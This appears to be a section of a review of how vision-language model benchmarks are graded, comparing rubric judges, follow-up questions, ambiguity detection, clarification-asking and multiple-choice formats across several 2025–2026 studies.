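One question asks where a camera was before someone took it down, and the reference answer is "above the projector". The reply "on the wall near the ceiling" gets 3 points because it is compatible with the reference but leaves out the projector. "On the wall near the door" gets 2 because it names the wrong landmark, and "in the bathroom" gets 0, whereas string matching would reject all three.

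*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics to grade answers to 522 questions about things that people infer from a picture or video, such as whether a car would fit into a parking space. Each question's writer also writes the reference answer and one or more criteria, and three reviewers in turn must approve the result. A judge, Claude Opus 5, receives the question, the reference answer, the criteria and the reply, but not the picture or video. It assesses each criterion separately, and the reply counts as correct only if it meets all of them.

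Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PerceptionRubrics*, apply criteria to descriptions of 1,038 crowded or detailed images. Their rubrics come mostly from models:

1. Three models describe an image, compare their descriptions and rewrite them until they agree on the best one. The researchers discard the image if the models don't agree.
2. People check the agreed description, which averages 770 words.
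3. Gemini 3 Pro extracts a few essential facts from it, about four per image. These are the "Must-Right" criteria.
4. Gemini 3 Pro also compares replies from other models with the description and turns their common mistakes into "Easy-Wrong" criteria, about six per image.

A text-only judge then marks each criterion as met or not. If a description misses any essential fact, it scores 0. Otherwise, its score is the share of Easy-Wrong criteria it meets.

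The instructions for the essential facts in natural scenes deliberately allow different levels of detail. They tell the model to require a "dog" rather than a "golden retriever", and to leave out colours unless they are needed to tell two objects apart. Both "dog" and "golden retriever" therefore pass, which a single reference answer can't guarantee. The Easy-Wrong criteria are stricter. If one requires a red car, an accurate description that mentions only a car fails it.

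### Do the grades agree with people and with other judges?

| | MM-Lifelong | Humanity's Sixth Sense | PerceptionRubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with people | three volunteers graded 400 replies | 20 people answered the questions and scored 93.1% | the ranking of five models matched one from people's votes |
| Effect of other judges | agreement of 0.89 and 0.90 with the main judge | scores for a model differed by up to 3.6 points | scores differed by about 6% |
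| Order of the models | not reported | unchanged for five models | unchanged for three models |

Chen, Lu and colleagues offer the most direct check. They measure agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalises large differences more than small ones. Agreement was 0.63 between the judge and the volunteers' consensus, and 0.67 between pairs of volunteers. This comparison slightly favours the judge, because a consensus is less erratic than one volunteer's scores and should be easier to agree with. The judge was also off by an average of 0.69 points out of 5, so its score for a single reply is only a rough guide.

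The volunteers used the same frozen rubrics as the judge. Their agreement with the judge shows that it applies the rubrics roughly as people would, but both would probably reject a valid alternative that a rubric left out.

The other two judges agreed with the main judge, and with each other (0.95), far more than the main judge agreed with people. Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that the grades are right. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern for text-only tasks, where clarifying the rubrics made judges agree more with each other but not with people.

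The unchanged rankings also provide only limited reassurance. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Claude Fable 5 led Claude Opus 5 by 2.3 points under the main judge, but by only 0.2 points, or one question out of 522, under GPT-5.6-terra. The three models in the *PerceptionRubrics* test normally score about 70, 52 and 36, so a 6% shift could hardly have changed their order.

*PerceptionRubrics* has better evidence from its comparison with Vision Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between their replies. A random ranking of five models would have only a 1 in 120 chance of matching another. As with VQAonline, though, this is weak evidence that individual replies are graded fairly.

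People scored 93.1% on *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, which is indirect evidence that its rubrics accept most answers people give. However, Guo and colleagues kept only questions for which all the reviewers agreed on the answer, so the score is weak evidence of how well rubrics would work for questions with several valid answers.

### Valid replies that the authors did not foresee

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* instructs its judge to treat the reference as the truth if a reply disagrees with it. The judge can't see the picture, so this rule prevents it from guessing. But a good alternative answer also fails unless the author thought of it, as some published examples suggest.

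One question asks who in a room seems to be paying the least attention to a meeting. GPT-6 Astra chose a man looking towards the camera instead of the speaker. The reference answer is a woman looking down. Either choice seems defensible from these descriptions, and a person who looks down in a meeting may be taking notes.

In another example, the model was asked what caused a pile of debris, and it answered that an earthquake had probably toppled some gravestones. The best answer, according to the reference, is that the cause can't be determined because there could be several explanations. That standard is reasonable, but nothing in the question indicates that the model is expected to decline to name a cause.

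In a third example, the image shows a robot lying upside down, and the question is what would have to happen for it to move by itself. The reference answer is that someone must flip it over. GPT-6 Sol answered that the robot needed power and a program to turn its wheels. This is probably true but misses the visible problem, so a rubric with partial credit could reasonably give it one or two points out of five.

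In each case, a small group decided which answers count. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that agreement within a narrow pool of annotators doesn't make an inference universal. They advise reading the results on people's intentions and feelings as measures of agreement with the annotators, not as facts about the people in the pictures.

In *PerceptionRubrics*, models make most of these choices. Gemini 3 Pro helped write the descriptions and drafted the criteria, so the scoring might favour its own way of describing a picture. It was also one of the 25 models tested, and came fourth. Seed-1.8, which also helped write the descriptions, finished well behind several models that hadn't, so any advantage from helping wasn't decisive.

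Sample replies can reveal missing alternatives before the rubrics are final. Chen, Lu and colleagues used them mainly to find common wordings and errors, not to determine the correct answer. A later model may still give a valid answer that none of the samples contained. The experts who rated VQAonline could accept such a reply, but the MM-Lifelong judge is not allowed to revise the rubric. Freezing the rubrics means every model is graded by the same criteria, but correcting an omission then requires regrading the earlier replies.

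### How weights change the scores

In the bicycle example, the rubric gives full credit for mentioning either the repair or the girl. If it required both, the first and third replies would each meet one of the two criteria and earn half the points with partial credit. Under the all-or-nothing rule of *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, all four replies would then score 0, the same as under exact match.

About 72% of the questions in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* have only one criterion, so the rule makes no difference to them. It does matter for a question about why a woman takes objects from other workers. GPT-6 Astra, using software that let it examine the video repeatedly, answered that she was checking whether the pieces had been made correctly. In the reference answer, she inspects the pieces and hands each one back. The reply gave the reason, which was all the question asked for, but it met only half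 of the criteria and counted as wrong.

In *PerceptionRubrics*, the rule for essential facts changes the ranking of some models. The middle column below combines the published accuracy on the two kinds of criteria, weighting every criterion equally.

| Model | Share of all criteria met | Official score |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.8 | 79.5% | 54.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 78.8% | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.4% | 55.2 |
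| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 43.7% | 8.4 |

Of the top three models, GPT-5.5 meets the smallest share of criteria but has the highest official score, because it gets more of the essential facts right. Wei and colleagues defend the strict rule by arguing that people regard some errors, such as a wrong digit in a financial table, as complete failures. This argument is convincing for a financial table, but less so for a street description that omits the weather.

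The strict rule also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of essential facts, and its errors are independent, a perfect description with four essential facts has about an 8% chance of scoring 0.

Partial credit can be too generous. One MM-Lifelong question lists three snacks and asks in which order a streamer bought them. The correct order earns 5 points. A wrong order earns up to 3, depending on the longest run of items that appear in the correct order, with gaps allowed. Four of the five wrong orders earn 3 points, and the fully reversed order earns 2. A random order therefore earns 3.17 points on average, or 63%, while the best system scores 42% on the whole benchmark. With exact match, random guessing would average 17% on this question.

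Qwen3.8-27B earned 3 points on this question, although its written reasoning included a note that the sampled frames didn't clearly show the purchases. It guessed two of the three snacks and answered that the streamer hadn't bought the third.

A rubric's scoring levels can also be hard to justify. In another MM-Lifelong question, one girl in a game chose to split a prize and the other chose to steal it. A reply that reverses the two choices gets 2 points although it is wrong about both girls, while a reply that both chose to steal gets 1 point although it is right about one of them.

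If a rubric doesn't fix the weights, the judge has to choose them. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tested this on text-only tasks, using pairs of replies where the criteria conflicted and the rubric didn't determine a winner. Six open models still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 such cases. The three image benchmarks reduce this problem by setting the scoring rule in advance, so readers can at least see the rule and dispute it.

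### What rubrics cost

Rubrics take more work per question than short reference answers. Annotating MM-Lifelong took an average of 19 minutes per question for a day of video game recordings, 33 minutes for a week of daily life and 51 minutes for the livestreams, or about 930 hours for the whole benchmark. Much of this time probably went into finding the relevant moments in the video, so a rubric for a single photograph should take much less.

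Reviewing questions can take as much work as writing them. Guo and colleagues' annotators wrote 3,466 questions, of which 522 (about 15%) made it into the benchmark. Most of the rejected questions failed in the first round, often because the answer was directly visible or a matter of opinion.

*PerceptionRubrics* saves labour by having people correct drafts instead of writing from scratch. The annotators found that the drafts needed little restructuring, but they had to look closely for small errors. In one case, the models described dust thrown up by a racing car's wheels as part of its bodywork. If annotators miss such an error, it can become a criterion that penalises every accurate description.

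*RubricRAG* (2026) tested whether models could fully replace people in writing rubrics for text-only tasks. Judges told good replies from bad ones better with rubrics that people had written for each question than with more general rubrics or none. Models wrote better rubrics when shown existing ones for similar questions, but these were still worse than the rubrics people wrote.

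## Can the question be changed so that fewer answers are valid?

A rubric's author has to foresee the valid answers, and a narrower question has fewer of them. "What are the sticks for?" allows "balance", "pushing" and "skating", while "Do the sticks help the skiers keep their balance?" allows only "yes". But the second question tests less, because it already contains the answer the model was supposed to find.

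### Cropping and follow-up questions

In their 2024 benchmark, Ging and colleagues tried to narrow questions without giving the answer away. Their largest test uses ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures with 1,000 possible labels, some as specific as "Lakeland terrier". "What's this?" has many good answers for such pictures. A model might answer "a tree with no leaves" for a picture with the label "porcupine", and both could be right. The procedure has six steps:

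1. Crop the picture to the largest object that has the label.
2. Ask a general question, such as "What's this?"
3. Compare the reply's embedding with those of all 1,000 labels. If the correct label is the closest, the reply counts as correct and the procedure ends.
4. Otherwise, compare the reply with the broader categories above the correct label in WordNet, and pick the closest. If the label is "Newfoundland dog" and the reply is "A black dog standing in the water", the closest category is "dog".
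5. If the similarity between the reply and this category is at least 0.37, ask "What type of dog is this?" If it is lower, ask "What type of object is this?"
6. Score the second reply in the same way as the first.

Cropping is meant to settle which object the question is about, and the follow-up settles how much detail the answer needs. The table shows the share of correct replies for five of the eight models.

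| Model | Whole picture, first question | Cropped picture, first question | Cropped picture, after follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 (OPT version) | 49.0% | 57.1% | 67.2% |
| LLaVA | 42.8% | 45.1% | 57.1% |
| InstructBLIP (Vicuna version) | 32.0% | 39.7% | 55.1% |
| BLIP | 23.7% | 24.5% | 34.7% |
| X2-VLM (large version) | 22.8% | 23.7% | 33.5% |

The follow-up raised accuracy across the eight models by an average of 32% in relative terms, or about 11 percentage points. The models date from 2022 and 2023, so the figures are weak evidence about current models. The follow-up did not change the ranking of the eight models on ImageNet.

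Cropping added about 5 points on average, but less than a point for each of the three models that accept larger pictures. Four of the five models that shrink every picture to 224 by 224 pixels gained between 7 and 9 points. Cropping also enlarges the object, so much of the benefit may have come from a better view rather than a clearer question.

The threshold of 0.37 is meant to keep the follow-up from revealing the category. If a model has already described a dog, the word "dog" adds no information. But Ging and colleagues set the threshold by looking at examples, and the program takes the category from the correct label, so a wrong reply can still lead to a follow-up that contains a hint. If a model called the Newfoundland a wolf and the similarity to "dog" was high enough, the follow-up would correct the mistake. Narrow categories could reveal more. ImageNet has 23 kinds of terrier, so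 asking for the type of terrier cuts the possible labels from 1,000 to 23.

The follow-up also gives the model a second attempt. A model that first calls the dog a Labrador gets another try, even though its answer was wrong rather than too general. Correct first answers are kept, so the follow-up can't lower accuracy. Asking "What type of object is this?" after every miss would show how much of the 11 points comes from the second attempt alone.

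A follow-up question can also have several valid answers. For a picture labeled "slip-on shoe", X2-VLM answered "shoe". The program then asked, "What type of shoe is this?", and the model replied "black". "What style of shoe is this?" would have been clearer. The question about the blue children's T-shirt had the same problem. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained models to rewrite ambiguous questions, which could help here.

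The procedure depends on a hierarchy of labels. It works for dogs and shoes, but no hierarchy leads from "balance" to "pushing", so it can't narrow the question about the ski poles.

### Can models tell when a question is ambiguous?

Benchmark designers could also look for ambiguous questions and remove or rewrite them. *Acknowledging Focus Ambiguity in Visual Questions* (Chen, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) introduces VQ-FocusAmbiguity, a dataset for testing whether models can recognize ambiguous questions. It has 5,500 questions, 2,437 of them ambiguous, and outlines every region of the image that each question could be about. The ambiguous questions have a median of three such regions.

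Most of the questions are new. Annotators wrote or chose them for pictures from PACO, a dataset that already had outlines of objects and their parts. Others come from VQAv2 and VizWiz. The researchers examined 265 ambiguous questions to find out what caused the ambiguity.

| Source | Questions examined | Several things of the same kind | Several things of different kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 91 | 77 | 9 |
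| VizWiz | 74 | 3 | 66 |
| PACO | 100 | 83 | 9 |

"What is next to the mirror?" is an example of the first type if there are two mirrors. "What is this?" is an example of the second if the picture shows several objects. Rarer cases include "What is in the picture?" when a painting hangs on the wall.

Making the noun plural sometimes removes the ambiguity. "What color is the kite?" is unclear if the image shows two kites, but "What color are the kites?" covers both. Only 4.7% of the ambiguous questions contained a plural noun, compared with 23.8% of the clear ones.

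Chen, Tseng and colleagues asked four models whether each question was ambiguous, using five different prompts. The table shows each model's best result.

| Model | Correct | Questions it called ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.6% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.5% | 59.0% |
| Molmo-7B | 56.9% | 48.1% |
| InternVL2-76B | 56.7% | 27.9% |

A program that labeled every question clear would be right about 56% of the time, so the last two models barely beat it. The prompt also mattered. With the simplest one, Molmo labeled 99.5% of the questions ambiguous, and asking it to think step by step raised its accuracy by 18.4 points. All four models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

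The second task was to outline all the regions that a question could be about. The best system used Molmo to point at the regions and another program, SAM, to outline whatever lay at each point. It scored 24.3 out of 100 on mean average precision, a measure that rewards finding more of the valid regions and penalises wrong ones. The other two systems scored below 15. One of them, GLaMM, only ever outlined a single region per question.

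These low scores partly result from the scoring, because stored regions can be incomplete, just as stored answers can. According to *Focus Ambiguity in Visual Questions* (2026), a follow-up project, 33% of the ambiguous examples lack some of the valid regions, so a system that finds a missing region loses credit for it.

The usual measure, shared area divided by total area, is also too strict for this purpose. In one example, SAM outlined only the leg of a duck. If the leg makes up a tenth of the duck, the outline scores 0.1, although it shows which duck is meant. The follow-up project instead measures what fraction of the system's outline lies inside a valid region, so the leg would score 1. A second measure penalises outlines that spread over several interpretations.

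Even a perfect detector would leave most of the problem unsolved. Chen, Tseng and colleagues checked 4,440 questions from the VQA Therapy dataset, each with at least two different answers that people had confirmed. Only 165 (3.7%) could refer to more than one region. The true share may be somewhat higher because of the dataset's selection rules, but most questions with several answers are clear about which object they mean, like the one about the T-shirt.

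### Asking for every valid answer

Benchmark designers can ask for all valid answers to a question instead of narrowing it. The reply "balance and pushing" shows that the model can identify both answers, and the score no longer depends on which one it gives.

Models rarely ask for clarification unprompted. *RAcQUEt* (Testoni, Plank and Fernández, 2025) studied questions that could refer to several things in a picture. People often asked which one was meant or answered for each, while models tended to pick one without mentioning the others.

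In *Looking Beyond the One*, Chen, Zou and colleagues examined whether models fail to detect the ambiguity or detect it but don't report it. The models' hidden states, the numbers a model computes while producing a reply, contained signs that a question had several valid answers even when the reply gave only one. The researchers used these signs to decide when a model should answer for several regions of the image. This produced more valid answers, and they report that it avoided excessive hallucination (invented content).

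Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026), in *AmbiSteer*, tested a similar idea on three open models with about 8 billion parameters each. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect pairs of replies to the same question and picture. One reply lists several possibilities or asks which one is meant, and the other commits to a single possibility.
2. Record the model's hidden states for both replies and average the differences over all pairs. The result is a steering vector, v.
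3. While the model writes a new reply, change its hidden states from h to h + αv. A positive α encourages listing or asking, and a negative α encourages a direct answer.
4. Train a simple classifier to predict from the hidden states whether a question is ambiguous, and use its prediction to choose the sign of α.

The test questions came from two datasets, AQuA and ClearVQA. Half of the questions in each test were clear and needed only a direct answer. For the other half, the models were supposed to list the possibilities on AQuA and ask for clarification on ClearVQA. The table shows averages over the three models and both datasets. In both rows, the prompt also told the model to list the possibilities or ask for clarification if the question was unclear.

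| Method | Listed or asked, ambiguous questions | Listed or asked, clear questions | Appropriate replies overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always steer towards listing or asking | 86.4% | 66.3% | 59.0% |
| Let the classifier choose | 73.6% | 17.0% | 77.0% |

Without the classifier, the models listed several answers or asked for clarification on two thirds of the clear questions. As a result, they did slightly worse overall than with the instruction alone, when they replied appropriately in about 62% of cases. The classifier labeled 93.8% of the AQuA questions correctly but only 77.2% of the ClearVQA questions, and its mistakes caused most of the remaining errors on ClearVQA.

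A text-only judge counted a reply as "appropriate" if it listed several possibilities, so a list of things that aren't in the picture could pass. To see how often lists were wrong, Riedler and colleagues had a person compare replies with the pictures. Of 50 replies to ambiguous AQuA questions, between 26 and 31, depending on the model, listed several possibilities and described them correctly. Another 9 to 16 listed several but contained factual errors, so roughly a quarter to a third of the lists were partly wrong. The models also made factual errors on clear questions, though fewer, so listing didn't cause all of these mistakes.

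A benchmark that asks for every valid answer must check each item in the reply. This requires either a complete set of reference answers or a judge that can reliably interpret the image, and neither is easy to get. Asking for every answer makes the task clearer, but it also makes the score depend more on the references.

### Letting the model ask

Jian, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask*, trained models to ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous, such as when it's unclear which mug someone means. To build their dataset, ClearVQA, they started with clear questions. A language model removed part of each one or made it vaguer, then wrote a question that would recover the missing information. The dataset also keeps the original question and its answer, so a benchmark can reply to the tested model's question and then score its final answer against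 a single reference.

In tests by Riedler and colleagues, models almost never asked for clarification by default. Qwen3-VL did so for 44% of the ambiguous questions when the prompt told it to, and for 92% when steering was added.

ClearVQA's ambiguity is artificial, and deleting words doesn't always make a question ambiguous. If a picture shows only one dog, "the brown dog" and "the dog" refer to the same animal. Riedler and colleagues found many ClearVQA questions that weren't ambiguous, and had to relabel the data before using it.

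Jang and Kim trained models to choose between four responses: answering directly, working out from context what the user means, listing the possibilities, and asking for clarification. This is closer to what a helpful person does, but whoever builds the benchmark has to decide which response is best for each question. When Jang and Kim checked this with human raters, they found that people don't always agree.

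### Multiple choice

In a multiple-choice test, the model picks one of several given answers, so the scoring program only has to check whether the letter is correct. An answer like "for balancing" can't lose credit for its wording, because the model doesn't write it. The options also clarify what kind of answer the question calls for. If they are "blue", "red", "green" and "yellow", the question about the T-shirt is clearly about colour.

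Ging and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between choosing an answer from a list and writing one. A version of BLIP-2 that picked the best of the 1,000 ImageNet labels for each cropped picture was right 69.2% of the time. The two versions that wrote their answers scored 57.1% and 54.5% on the first question, and 67.2% and 64.7% after the follow-up. The versions differ in other ways, but the results suggest that much of the gap arose because the first question didn't make clear how specific the answer should be.

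The main drawback is that options give information away. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest from m options. Its expected score is

score = k + (1 − k) / m.

With k at 60% and four options, the score is 70%. If the model can rule out two wrong options on every question without looking at the picture, it guesses between the remaining two and scores 80%, a gain of 10 points with no improvement in its vision. For the ski poles, someone who had never seen the picture could pick the right answer from the options "balance", "seven", "purple" and "no". By 2016, researchers had described a system that did well on a multiple-choice test using only the answer options. Running a model without the pictures is a simple way to check for this problem.

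More plausible wrong options make guessing harder. *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation* uses language models to write them. But the more plausible an option is, the more likely it is to be valid. If "pushing" were listed as a wrong option for the question about the ski poles, a model that chose it would lose credit for a valid answer, just as in an open-ended test. Someone therefore has to check every wrong option against the picture, though checking a few options is still easier than listing every valid answer.

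Multiple choice doesn't remove every formatting problem either, as GPT-5 nano's prose replies to such a test showed.

### What gets lost without ambiguous questions

People ask ambiguous questions, and a wrong guess about what they mean can be dangerous. Chen, Tseng and colleagues describe a blind person who asks what "the cleaning product" is when the picture shows both dish soap and window cleaner. If a model names only the soap, the person could end up washing dishes with window cleaner. A benchmark without such questions wouldn't reveal this failure.

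Removing ambiguous questions from a benchmark with a single reference answer loses little information about how models handle ambiguity, because the standard scoring doesn't measure it. Suppose a question asks about "the bottle" in an image that shows two, and the stored answer is "dish soap". A model that answers "dish soap" and ignores the other bottle gets full credit. A model that asks "Which bottle do you mean?" gets none, although its reply is safer. Measuring how models handle ambiguity takes a separate test that gives credit for asking for clarification or listing the possible answers.

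Many questions are also ambiguous only because the dataset leaves out their context. A child who asks "What is this?" usually points at something, and cropping the image can serve the same purpose. *IRIS* (2026) uses the asker's eye movements to work out what they mean. Ten participants wrote questions about the same 50 pictures. One picture showed both apples and marshmallows, and the question was whether "the food" was healthy. The supplement to *Acknowledging Focus Ambiguity in Visual Questions* proposes an interface that shows the possible regions and lets the user click on the right one. A real user could supply the information these approaches add, whereas a follow-up based on the correct label uses information that only the benchmark has.

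A separate test of ambiguity would need realistic questions. Ambiguous questions from VQAv2 are mostly unclear because the picture shows several things of the same kind, while those from VizWiz, which come from real users, mostly contain vague words like "this". A model that learned to ask "Which mirror?" might still name the first object it recognised when a blind person asked "What is this?"
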